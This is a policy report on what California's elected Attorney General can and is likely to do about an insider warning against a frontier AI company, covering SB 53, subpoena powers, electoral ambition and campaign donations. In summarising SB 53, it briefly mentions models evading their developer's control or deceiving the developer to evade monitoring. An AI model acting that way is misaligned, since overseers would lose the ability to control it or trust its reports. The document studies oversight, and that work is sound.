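# Political incentives of California's elected Attorney General towards frontier AI companies

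## What can California's Attorney General do with a warning from inside an AI company?

California's Attorney General is the state's chief law officer and heads the California Department of Justice. Californians elect the Attorney General every four years, on the same ballot as the governor, and nobody may serve more than two terms. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, won re-election in November 2026.

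California's Attorney General matters to artificial intelligence partly because several frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general AI models, have their headquarters in the state. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of such models, and oversees charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under SB 53, some AI company employees can also warn the Attorney General of catastrophic danger and keep their legal protection against retaliation.

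### The elected head and the permanent staff

The state constitution requires the Attorney General to see that California's laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced", but makes the office "subject to the powers and duties of the Governor". A warning from inside an AI company would reach an office with many other responsibilities. In the California Attorney General's *Defending, Protecting, Delivering* (2025), a year-end review, Bonta thanked nearly 6,000 employees for a year that included 52 lawsuits over federal actions, as well as fentanyl seizures, housing cases against cities and a police reform agreement. Only a few lines of the review were about AI, mostly about children and companion chatbots and about federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

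Bonta does not read most of what his office receives. The California Legislature's *California Government Code § 11182* (1945) allows the head of a department to delegate investigative powers to its officers. In practice, deputy attorneys general run investigations and draft the court papers, and most of them are civil servants who stay when the officeholder changes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name on its front page: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies.

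A warning probably has to convince a career lawyer that the evidence is good and that a law applies. If the case would be against a famous company, the Attorney General probably also has to want to bring it. Votes, money and ambition directly influence the Attorney General, but deputies who know what the Attorney General will approve may well adjust what they recommend.

### An invented case

An insider allegation is a current or former employee's report that a company or its leaders are doing something dangerous or unlawful.

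Suppose an engineer at a large frontier AI company tells the Attorney General's office that a few executives have private access to an unreleased model and keep their use of it out of the logs that the safety team reviews. The engineer says the executives are using the model to entrench their own power, by planning how to outmanoeuvre the board and collecting damaging material on critics and officials. The engineer has access records and some internal messages, but has not seen most of what the model produced. Nobody has been injured and no money is missing. The company's published safety framework promises that staff monitor all internal use of its strongest models.

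These facts are alarming if true, but they are hard for a law enforcement office to act on. Most of the law the Attorney General can use depends on harm, deception or misused assets, and seeking power inside a company is not in itself an offence.

### Investigative subpoenas

The office would start with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that it can issue before any lawsuit. This authority is old and broad. The California Legislature's *Government Code section 11180* lets the head of each state department "make investigations and prosecute actions" on subjects within the department's jurisdiction. *Government Code section 11181* allows them to summon witnesses, demand papers and other records, ask written questions, and share evidence of unlawful activity with other prosecutors, including those of other states and the federal government.

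The office needs to show very little at this stage. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". The court required that the department have authority over the subject, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. A corporation cannot withhold its records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, and neither can the person who keeps them. Individuals can still refuse to incriminate themselves through their own testimony, so in the invented case the office could probably get the access logs but might not get the executives to explain them.

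The subpoena power is weakest at enforcement, because a company that ignores a subpoena faces no penalty until the Attorney General's office wins a superior court order. In *Brovelli*, a deputy issued the subpoena to the block maker, Rocklite, on December 14, 1960. By early January a judge had ordered the company to comply, and a later ruling held the company and four officers in contempt. In August 1961, eight months after the subpoena, the California Supreme Court annulled the contempt order because the papers lacked a legally required notice telling the employee who received them that the office was serving them on the company. Companies can also delay an investigation by answering subpoenas without giving much new information. In a complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted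 messages. If executives are using a model to consolidate control, an eight-month delay could decide whether they succeed.

### Consumer protection and public nuisance

Once it has evidence, the office's most flexible ground for a lawsuit is the Unfair Competition Law. According to a list of penalties published by the California Attorney General, the law covers "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and the remedies are an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The word "unlawful" lets the office treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition too. Bonta has also said that much of this needs no new statute, and his office issued two legal advisories in 2025 on how existing California law applies to businesses that develop, sell or use AI.

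In the invented case, the office could allege deception if the company had told customers and the public that it monitored all internal use of its strongest models while executives were evading the monitoring. The office could also bring a false advertising claim, which carries a separate penalty of up to $2,500 per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for 400 customers would be $1 million. An injunction would probably matter more than the money, because a judge could order the company to restore the logs and keep them.

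The claim is weaker against the conduct a company lied about than against the lie itself. If a company had promised nothing about internal use, the office would have to argue that its executives' secret use of a model was "unfair", which is a much vaguer case to bring before a judge.

Local officials can also use the Unfair Competition Law. The 2019 text of the California Legislature's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 17206* lists district attorneys, the city attorneys of the largest cities, and the city attorney of any combined city and county. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is California's only combined city and county. If the Attorney General declined a consumer protection case, a local office could still bring it, though few could match the state's staff.

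Under the older law of public nuisance, the state must show that a condition harms health, or interferes with the use of property or the comfortable enjoyment of life, for a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The remedy is abatement, a court order to end the condition. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reported that Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance and consumer protection law. Public nuisance law would do little for the engineer, because a plan that has not yet affected anyone outside the company is hard to describe as a public nuisance. That would change if the executives' model had been breaking into other people's computers.

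### Oversight of charities

The Attorney General supervises charitable assets on the public's behalf. If a charity's directors breach their duties or use its assets for something other than its stated purpose, the Attorney General can go to court, even if no member of the public has been injured. The court can then make the directors account for what they did, order assets returned, or remove directors.

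This is the closest fit for the invented case, provided the company is OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation holds its control of the business for its charitable mission, and executives who used a secret model to escape that control would be taking it from the charity. The Attorney General has used this position before. OpenAI needed sign-off from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general for its 2025 restructuring, and *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) reports that Bonta gave his after pressing for changes.

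The Attorney General's power over charities is useless for most AI companies other than OpenAI, since no charity controls Google, Meta or Anthropic. Even at OpenAI, the for-profit company owns the model and employs the staff, and its lawyers would surely argue that a charity regulator has no authority over its internal operations.

### Penalties under SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of these laws that the legislature wrote with frontier AI in mind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)) applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing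 how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of its models. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance.

The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer on any of four grounds:

- it failed to publish or transmit a document the act requires;
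- it made a false or misleading statement of the prohibited kind;
- it failed to report a critical safety incident;
- it did not comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in the "large" class, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations, so a long-running breach might count as one or many. Its penalty section also doesn't provide for injunctions, so to make a company change its conduct, the office would have to pair SB 53 with another law, most likely the Unfair Competition Law.

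To meet the definition of "catastrophic risk", a risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this leaves out cyberattacks and thefts, at any scale, that a model commits because a human told it to. In the invented case, the model is following the executives' instructions, so the harm would probably fall outside the definition, however much power they gained.

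That leaves the framework and the public statements. If the framework promises monitoring of internal use and executives evade that monitoring, the company has broken its own framework. Anyone at the company who publicly claimed compliance may also have made a false statement, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith. This is a usable case, but it would be weaker against a company that had chosen to promise less or to write a vaguer framework.

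Earlier versions of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a stronger law. In one early version, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the Attorney General would have run the incident-reporting system and could have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation. A later Assembly analysis records that the bill's supporters gave up the rule-making power and a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. By the final floor analysis, the Legislature had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Attorney General kept the exclusive power to sue for the penalty. A district attorney could try to treat a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

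### Who may report, and what goes elsewhere

SB 53 protects "covered employees" who go to the Attorney General, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Under both laws, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, which is a fairly generous standard. Neither law protects contractors, although LawAI notes that AI companies often use them for safety testing.

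The engineer should therefore report a broken framework and a false public statement without using the word "catastrophic", even though the engineer believes that executives are taking control of the company with a secret AI system. Luskin (2025) argued in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that such narrow definitions will discourage employees with reasonable concerns from coming forward.

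Much of the information that would help the office check the engineer's account goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead. Developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries after a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a law enforcement agency. Large developers also send Cal OES a confidential summary, normally every three months, of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

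Those summaries give the state its best, though limited, view of unreleased models. If nobody at the company assessed the executives' use, the company has nothing to summarise. Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports and employee reports with other parts of government, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. The Attorney General could still subpoena the underlying assessments from the company if someone had given the office a reason to ask for them.

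### The decision not to act

None of these laws obliges the Attorney General to open a case, and the investigative power says only that the office "may" investigate. SB 53 directs Cal OES to review incident reports from developers, but does not require the Attorney General to review reports from employees. The closest thing to an obligation is in California's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, which sets up a whistleblower hotline in the Attorney General's office. The office "shall refer" calls to the appropriate authority for "review and possible investigation", but the section does not require an investigation. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene against a catastrophic risk if the company has broken no law. California courts also will not ordinarily order a prosecutor to bring a case, because that choice belongs to the prosecutor.

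This freedom makes sense because some tips are mistaken or malicious, and an office that had to pursue every tip would investigate none of them well. Most decisions not to pursue a matter, which lawyers call declinations, are probably sensible.

Outsiders can rarely check what the Attorney General does with a warning. Employee reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law. California's *Government Code section 11183* makes it a misdemeanor for an officer to improperly disclose private information obtained by subpoena. This protects people under investigation, but it also keeps abandoned investigations hidden. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about employee warnings, but the report only has to cover warnings that the office "reviewed", so it could leave out any that nobody read.

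Even the engineer who sent the warning might never learn what the Attorney General did with it, because the Attorney General doesn't have to reply. A large developer, by contrast, must give an employee who uses its internal reporting channel a monthly update on what it is doing about the complaint. The hotline law keeps a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, which partly addresses the criticism from Luskin and LawAI that reports to the state lack confidentiality, but it doesn't guarantee confidentiality afterwards.

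The law determines what the Attorney General can do with the engineer's warning but leaves open whether they act on it, so their political incentives matter a great deal. A lawsuit against a well-known AI company is public from the first day, and the Attorney General has to defend it to a judge, the press and the company's allies. Taking no action carries no political risk unless the engineer goes to a newspaper, and SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who do that.

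## Do votes and the hope of higher office reward taking on an AI company?

Ambition is the usual reason to expect an elected prosecutor to take on a powerful company. *Lure of Direct Impact Draws Members of Congress into Attorney General Roles*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, repeats an old joke that "AG" stands for "aspiring governor". The joke fits California's attorneys general well. But ambition may not help the engineer in the invented case, because an attorney general who wants higher office also wants to avoid losing in public, and has easier opponents than an AI company.

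### Where earlier attorneys general went

Eight people served as Attorney General between 1971 and 2021, when Bonta took office, according to the California Secretary of State's *History of California Constitutional Officeholders* (2026). All but one later ran for governor or the US Senate.

| Attorney General | In office | Next race for governor or senator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evelle Younger (R) | 1971–79 | Governor, 1978 | Lost |
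| George Deukmejian (R) | 1979–83 | Governor, 1982 | Won |
| John Van de Kamp (D) | 1983–91 | Governor, 1990 | Lost |
| Dan Lungren (R) | 1991–99 | Governor, 1998 | Lost |
| Bill Lockyer (D) | 1999–2007 | None (became state treasurer) | – |
| Jerry Brown (D) | 2007–11 | Governor, 2010 | Won |
| Kamala Harris (D) | 2011–17 | US Senate, 2016 | Won |
| Xavier Becerra (D) | 2017–21 | Governor, 2026 | Won |

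Four of the seven won, including all three who held the office after Lockyer. Lockyer had meant to run for governor too. Three years before the 2006 election, the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney General's Office Is Catbird Seat for Gubernatorial Hopeful Lockyer* rated him the early front-runner.

The office gives a candidate publicity. According to the same article, Lockyer got more press attention than any state officeholder except the governor, and more favourable attention than the governor did. In a single month he made headlines with evidence of price gouging by energy companies, a suit against a charity fundraiser over $1.5 million in donations, and fraud charges against dental clinics that he accused of mistreating poor children. Voters could easily picture the victims in these cases. The engineer's allegation has no victims yet and takes several minutes to explain.

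Seven campaigns are too few to show that the office made these careers. Before becoming Attorney General, Lockyer had led the state Senate, Brown had served two terms as governor, and Becerra had spent more than twenty years in Congress. The job probably also attracts people who already want higher office.

Becerra's victory, the most recent, owed little to fights with companies. KPBS's *Democrat Xavier Becerra advances to general election in race for California governor* (2026) describes him as a onetime afterthought who ran on his more than 35 years in public office and promised to keep California a chief antagonist of President Donald Trump. As attorney general, he had filed more than 120 legal actions against the first Trump administration, by the Durango Herald's count. He also benefited when Eric Swalwell, a leading Democrat, dropped out of the race after an allegation of sexual assault.

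### Bonta's decisions

Newsom appointed Bonta in April 2021 to replace Becerra, and Bonta won a full term in 2022. In CalMatters' *Will Attorney General Rob Bonta jump into the 2026 race for California* (2024), columnist Dan Walters suggested that Bonta was probably already running a shadow campaign for governor. Walters pointed to Bonta's constant press releases, saying he would not need them to win re-election as attorney general, which Walters called "a political cakewalk".

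Bonta then twice declined to run for governor. In February 2025 he said he would seek re-election instead and would support Harris if she ran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rob Bonta pulls name from governor's race, backs Harris to replace Newsom* (2025). Harris stayed out, and supporters urged Bonta to reconsider. He declined again in January 2026, although polls had shown the race wide open, as KQED's *Attorney General Rob Bonta Announces He Won't Run for Governor* reported.

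Rob Bonta's explanation, in his campaign's *Attorney General Rob Bonta Reaffirms His Commitment to Defending California* (2026), was that the fight against "corporate greed and vicious attacks from Washington" needed someone with courtroom experience. The list of achievements that followed was mostly about Washington, but also covered retail theft, fentanyl and housing. In that list, the campaign criticised no businesses except landlords and did not mention AI or technology companies.

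Bonta may have meant what he said, or he may have chosen a near-certain re-election over a crowded primary because it was safer. The public record fits both explanations. If the second is closer to the truth, his caution about his career might extend to risky lawsuits, but that is a guess.

Bonta's re-election was safe. The month before the vote, Law360 ran the headline *'Foregone' Outcome In Calif. AG Election Has National Impact*. His opponent was Michael Gates, a Republican and former Huntington Beach city attorney who had served briefly in Trump's Justice Department. The Associated Press called the race on election night, November 3, when Bonta had 63.6% of the early count, according to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). Later counts put him at about 65.5%, up from 59% in 2022. The secretary of state has until December 11 to certify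 the result, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

The term Bonta won in 2026 will be his last as Attorney General. California limits Attorneys General to two terms, not counting the remainder of a predecessor's term if less than half of it was left (Ballotpedia, *Article XX, California Constitution*). Bonta served only about 20 months of Becerra's four-year term, so that time doesn't count, but the terms he won in 2022 and 2026 do. Terms start on the Monday after January 1, so he must leave office by January 6, 2031.

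Any prediction of Bonta's next move is speculative. Becerra can seek a second term as governor in 2030, so Bonta might have to challenge a sitting governor of his own party or wait until 2034. California's US Senate seats, both held by Democrats, come up in 2028 and 2030, and Bonta could run in 2028 without giving up his current office. He could also follow Lockyer into a lesser state office, or follow Becerra into a federal post if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. A politician with no obvious vacancy to aim for has to stay popular with several audiences, including party leaders and donors who may like AI companies more than the average voter does.

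### Do Californians vote on AI?

Support for regulating AI in California depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. In July 2024, while the legislature was considering SB 1047, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians on the bill. It described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions, and 59% supported it. In another poll that summer, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, said it would create a new state agency and could expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

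The polls suggest that many Californians had no settled view of SB 1047, and that whoever described it first had a large advantage. An attorney general who sues an AI company can describe the case first, at a press conference. The company would reply with its own account, probably about jobs and innovation, and could afford to repeat it for years.

Voters can also favour regulation without choosing a candidate because of it. The 2026 results suggest that voters paid little attention to any part of the Attorney General's record. Bonta's share of the vote was within 0.2 percentage points of Becerra's in the race for governor, and in 2022 it was just as close to Newsom's. If many voters had rewarded or punished Bonta for particular cases, his share would probably have differed more from theirs.

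Party loyalty explains most of this. No Republican has won statewide office in California since Arnold Schwarzenegger's re-election in 2006, as CalMatters (2026) pointed out before the election. A Democratic attorney general is more at risk from another Democrat, but none ran against Bonta in the June 2026 primary, where his opponents were Gates and a Green Party activist. According to the Daily Bruin, Bonta campaigned on countering the Trump administration, and Gates on supporting local governments, managing money better and funding local police.

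A Democrat who wants to be governor does face a serious primary, in which organised groups matter more than they do in November. Labour groups gave Becerra some of his key endorsements after Swalwell left the race, and the state labour federation, the Teamsters and the nurses' union supported Bonta. Californian unions have campaigned for limits on how employers use AI, so they would have an obvious interest in a case about AI and jobs. They might well welcome the engineer's case too, but it would do much less for their members.

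### What political scientists have found

The political scientist Colin Provost has written several studies of why state attorneys general bring the cases they do. *State Attorneys General, Entrepreneurship, and Consumer Protection in the New Federalism* (Provost 2003) treats them as political entrepreneurs who look for market failures that would justify stronger regulation, because most of them have to win elections and many want higher office. Provost statistically modeled their decisions about multistate cases, in which several states act together against the same company.

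These joint cases date from the late 1970s. A history published by NAAG begins with a settlement with General Motors, after which a group of attorneys general pursued food companies such as McDonald's and Kellogg over health claims. An attorney general who joins such a case can announce it at home while other states do much of the work, and no single attorney general bears the loss if the case fails.

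Provost (2010), in *When is AG Short for Aspiring Governor?*, examined the reverse question of whether attorneys general who take part in multistate lawsuits are more likely to run for higher office. Ambition may lead attorneys general to join more cases to get noticed, or success in those cases may show them that they have a chance of promotion. Provost also examined the political scientist David Rohde's assumption that all politicians have "progressive ambition", meaning that they would accept a higher office if they had to sacrifice and risk nothing for it. If Rohde is right, Bonta's refusals to run are weak evidence of whether he would like to be governor and better evidence of what he thought he would have to sacrifice or risk by running.

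Money also motivates attorneys general. Provost (2014), in *Antitrust Law and Distributive Politics in the American States*, argues that even attorneys general from conservative states will set aside their principles for a share of a likely payment, particularly from a large, wealthy defendant. Frontier AI companies are wealthy, but SB 53's penalties are small for such companies, and the engineer's case might involve only a few violations. A consumer protection case involving millions of users could bring in far more money.

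Critics see the same incentives as a problem. *Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General* draws on all state antitrust actions from 1990 to 2008 and argues that shifting antitrust enforcement to the states tied litigation to the political incentives of attorneys general. A company sued by Bonta would probably make a similar complaint.

*Does Method Matter?* (2025) concludes that elected attorneys general are more likely than appointed ones to run for higher office afterwards, although it warns that the job differs from state to state. Voters elect attorneys general in 43 states and governors appoint them in five, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

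The best evidence that elections also change enforcement comes from a different office, that of state regulator. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, compared American states over time and found that those with elected regulators had policies more favourable to consumers. Their explanation is that a governor who appoints regulators stands for election on many issues at once, most of which matter more to voters than regulation, so the governor can give party elites and special interests what they want on regulation without losing votes. When voters elect a regulator separately, they have to think about regulation.

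This seems encouraging for the engineer, since Californians elect their Attorney General separately from the governor. But the explanation works best for an official who handles one subject, and the Attorney General handles many, so AI is again a small part of what voters are judging. An AI company that cared a great deal about one decision could have more influence over it than millions of voters who were focused on other issues.

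Shay applies similar reasoning to crime and predicts that when crime is high, states that elect their attorneys general will imprison more people, while states that appoint them will barely react. If that is right, elected attorneys general respond to what the public already fears. The public can't fear a company's secret plan before learning about it.

None of this research deals with AI companies, and most of it concerns cases in which consumers had lost money or competition had suffered. It supports the view that elected attorneys general look for popular cases against rich defendants, but it doesn't show that they look for early, technical cases based on one employee's word.

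### Florida, Texas and the cost of losing

Attorneys general in other states already see AI companies as good opponents. Florida's James Uthmeier, whom Governor Ron DeSantis appointed in 2025 and who was due to face voters in 2026, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His office advertised the suit as the first led by a state in the title of its press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

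Florida's complaint relies partly on information that insiders would have. It alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and disregarded experts inside and outside the company, which helps to show that the company knew of the danger. But Uthmeier presented the case as being about children at risk rather than about warnings. The release also described a criminal investigation that state prosecutors had opened a month earlier, after reading ChatGPT's conversations with a man who killed two people at Florida State University. The risk to children and the shooting give voters a reason to care about the case.

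Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was already running for the US Senate when he announced an investigation of Meta and Character.AI in August 2025. He said their chatbots were misleadingly marketed as mental health tools. Announcing an investigation is politically safer than suing, because a judge cannot dismiss an investigation and the press rarely reports on one that quietly ends.

Uthmeier and Paxton are Republicans, so these cases appeal to more than one party. But the companies they chose are based in California, so Florida would lose little if OpenAI cut jobs or moved. Bonta would be suing a large employer in his own state and would have to answer to the people who depend on it.

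Their choices support the first prediction, that ambition favours popular cases that make headlines. The second, that ambition makes attorneys general avoid public defeats, is harder to test because they don't announce the suits they were too cautious to bring. Timing reduces the political risk of losing, since an attorney general gets credit on the day of filing, while a loss may come years later, when the press has lost interest or someone else holds the office. Many cases also end in a settlement that both sides can describe as a success.

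Delay protects Bonta less than it protects most others, because a case he files early in his last term could reach a judgment before the 2030 elections, when he might be looking for another job. A rival could easily attack him for losing to a famous company, even without understanding the law.

The engineer's allegation is a poor fit for this kind of politics. To get the access logs before anyone can alter them, the office would have to work quietly, perhaps for months, which would earn Bonta no credit. If he announced an investigation early, as Paxton did, he would get publicity but also warn the executives. He could reduce the risk of defeat by sharing the evidence with other states and building a joint consumer protection case, but more people would then know about the investigation, and he would have to share the credit.

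If the engineer's account became public and the company could not explain it, an ambitious Attorney General would have more to gain by acting than by not acting, because the executives would make memorable defendants. By then, it might be too late to stop them.

### Suing the Trump administration

Suing the Trump administration is a more reliable way for Bonta to earn credit. By August 4, 2026, just over 18 months into Trump's second term, he had filed 82 lawsuits against it, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Highlights Broad Success in Litigation to Defend California's People*, 2026). California led or co-led 55 of them. The office had also filed more than 120 briefs supporting other people's cases, and had won 45 orders for early relief and 21 final orders.

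The office estimates that these suits are protecting $207 billion in funding, which is more than $8,000 for every dollar of the $25 million the legislature gave Bonta for the work. The estimate is the office's own and includes money that judges have protected only temporarily. Still, it is a very good number for a politician to quote, and a case about missing access logs would not produce a similar one.

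The suits are also politically safe in California. Most voters there oppose Trump, and the Democratic leaders of both houses of the legislature praised Bonta in the same announcement. Other states often share the work, and judges frequently grant early relief within weeks. A loss does Bonta little political harm because his supporters can blame the courts or the president, whereas they might blame him for losing to an AI company.

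Greg Abbott was following the same strategy in Texas more than a decade ago. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* reports that Abbott, then attorney general, described his working day as going to the office, suing the federal government and going home. He has since become governor. The article warns that attorneys general risk a backlash from courts and other politicians if their lawsuits look bitterly partisan. That risk gives Bonta some reason to sue defendants other than the federal government, and a company accused of endangering the public would be a less partisan target.

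The federal suits do not necessarily take lawyers away from AI cases. The legislature's $25 million helps pay for the suits. Some of the work on them falls to the office's civil rights lawyers, while the engineer's warning would more likely go to its consumer protection or charities lawyers. The team named on California's complaint against OpenAI is small enough that the office could staff one like it even in a busy year.

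Bonta's own time is harder to expand. Lockyer's staff counted 2,500 "management decisions" he made in a year, or about ten every working day, and Bonta also has to deal with a new federal lawsuit every week, which Lockyer did not. A deputy who wanted Bonta to approve an investigation of AI executives would be competing with cases that have court deadlines, earn the legislature's gratitude and stand a good chance of an early win. The deputy might reasonably wait for stronger evidence, even if the executives were using the model every day.

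This competition may ease before Bonta leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost two years before Bonta's. If a Democrat becomes president, most of the federal lawsuits will probably end, and Bonta will need other opponents if he wants to run for office in 2030. A large AI company might then be a much more attractive target, especially if the public has come to distrust it.

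## How does AI money reach the Attorney General, and does it change what the office does?

Another campaign would also cost Bonta a lot of money, and AI companies, their investors and their employees have become major political donors. California limits how much each of them can give directly to a candidate, but other routes have no limit, and most of the AI money in the state's 2026 elections went through those.

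### Routes and limits

The Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign finance regulator, lists the limits for 2025 and 2026 in its chart *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*.

| Gift | Limit |
|---|---|
| To a candidate for Attorney General, from a person, company or political committee | $9,800 per election |
| To the same candidate, from a small contributor committee | $19,600 per election |
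| To the same candidate, from a political party | No limit |
| To a party's account for state candidates | $49,000 a year |
| To the Attorney General's officeholder account | $8,100 a year |
| To a ballot measure committee, even one the Attorney General controls | No limit |

The contribution limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person or company could give Bonta's 2026 campaign up to $19,600. A small contributor committee, which pools gifts of up to $200 a year each from at least 100 people, can give twice as much. Unions use these committees heavily. The limit applies to each giver, so 20 executives at an AI company could have given Bonta $392,000 of their own money, on top of $19,600 from the company.

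A donor can also give to a political party, which can pass any amount to a candidate. But the party decides where the money goes, and it had little reason to spend much on a race that Bonta was certain to win.

The Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) raises money nationally. According to ProPublica's *Democratic Attorneys General Association, Inc*, it gives to Democratic candidates for attorney general, spends on their behalf and contributes to state and local parties. DAGA and its Republican counterpart, RAGA, can both take unlimited sums from companies. DAGA's gifts to Bonta's own campaign would presumably face the same $9,800 limit as any other committee's, so it could give him large-scale help only through the state party or by spending independently.

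An independent expenditure is election spending made without coordinating with the candidate, such as a group's own advertisements. A behested payment is one that a donor makes to a charity or public programme at an official's request. Neither has a limit, but the official must report behested payments once they reach $5,000 from one source in a year. Behested payments never enter a campaign account, but the official gets some of the credit for what they fund.

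The contribution limits would change if Bonta ran for another office. A candidate for governor can take $39,200 per election from each donor, or $78,400 over a primary and a general election. A US Senate candidate can take only $3,500 per election from each donor under federal limits, which makes a large number of well-paid supporters more valuable.

### The pay-to-play rule

Section 84308 of California's Government Code bars officials from accepting more than $500 from a party whose application they are deciding, both while the proceeding is pending and for 12 months after the decision. An official who knowingly accepted more than that from a party in the 12 months before the decision cannot take part in it.

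The rule does not bind the Attorney General. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 84308*, excludes "constitutional officers" from the agencies it covers, and the Attorney General is one. The exemption covers only the officer's own agency, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Officers and Agencies Under Government Code Section 84308*, so the rule would apply to Bonta if he voted as a member of another state body.

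Removing the exemption would make little difference to AI cases, because the rule covers licences, permits, contracts and similar entitlements, not investigations or lawsuits. Bonta's approval of OpenAI's restructuring comes closest to an entitlement, but it probably would not count as one. The Attorney General can therefore take $19,600 from a company he is investigating, even though a county planning commissioner cannot take $600 from a developer with a pending application.

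Some weaker safeguards remain. California's general conflict-of-interest law bars officials from decisions in which they have a financial interest, such as shares in the company, but a campaign contribution does not count as one. Trading a decision for a contribution is bribery, which is hard to prove without evidence of a bargain. Campaigns must disclose donors who give $100 or more, so journalists and opponents can look for suspicious contributions. Otherwise, the Attorney General decides whether to return a contribution or leave a case to the deputies.

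Disclosing donations works badly when an allegation is secret. A reporter could easily find that an executive at the engineer's company had given Bonta $19,600, but would have no reason to look without knowing that the engineer had sent a warning.

### Who paid for Bonta's 2026 campaign?

By July 28, 2026, Bonta had raised $2.74 million and his Republican opponent, Michael Gates, had raised $1.13 million, according to state filings compiled by CalMatters. By October 9, Bonta's total was $3.37 million and Gates's was $1.88 million (CalMatters, 2026). These totals exclude money that a candidate transferred from an earlier campaign.

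Independent spending was negligible. Five groups spent a total of about $23,000 to support Bonta, and the October figures showed no increase. None of the five was an AI group. The largest spender, the progressive organisation Courage California, spent about $11,000.

Unions were Bonta's biggest donors. Of the nine donors that had given him more than $19,600 by late July, eight were union committees and the ninth represents school administrators. Two Service Employees International Union committees gave the most among the unions, at $39,200 each. Together the nine donors gave about $246,000, or 9% of the total.

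The AI-linked gifts are smaller and mostly come from people who want stricter regulation:

- A committee called Californians for Responsible Artificial Intelligence gave $19,600. Its sponsor is Encode, an advocacy group that also co-sponsored SB 53.
- Jan Leike gave $19,600. Leike left OpenAI after saying it cared more about "shiny products" than safety, and led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.
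- William Saunders gave $19,600. A former OpenAI safety researcher of that name testified to the US Senate in 2024 about the company's safety practices.
- Michel Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, provided $803.02 of catering for a fundraiser in November 2025.

Krieger is the only one of these people whose employer is certain from the filing, which Transparency USA reproduces. CalMatters' list gives names and amounts but not employers. The identification of Jan Leike is fairly safe because the name is rare and Mission Local found it among the Anthropic staff who gave to a political committee that favours AI regulation. William Saunders is a common name, so that match is only probable.

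These four gifts come to about $59,600, or 2.2% of what Bonta had raised by late July. A broader count reaches 3.5% by adding $17,100 from Ronald Conway (presumably the veteran technology investor), $10,000 from the payments company Stripe, and $9,800 from Eirene AI. Including a total of $25,000 from two other donors named Conway would make it 4.4%. Apart from the catering, these sums include only donors who gave at least $9,000, so counting smaller gifts from AI employees would raise the share a little, as would counting gifts from relatives of AI executives or from suppliers to AI companies.

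Gates had at least one donor with an interest in AI. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, gave him $9,800.

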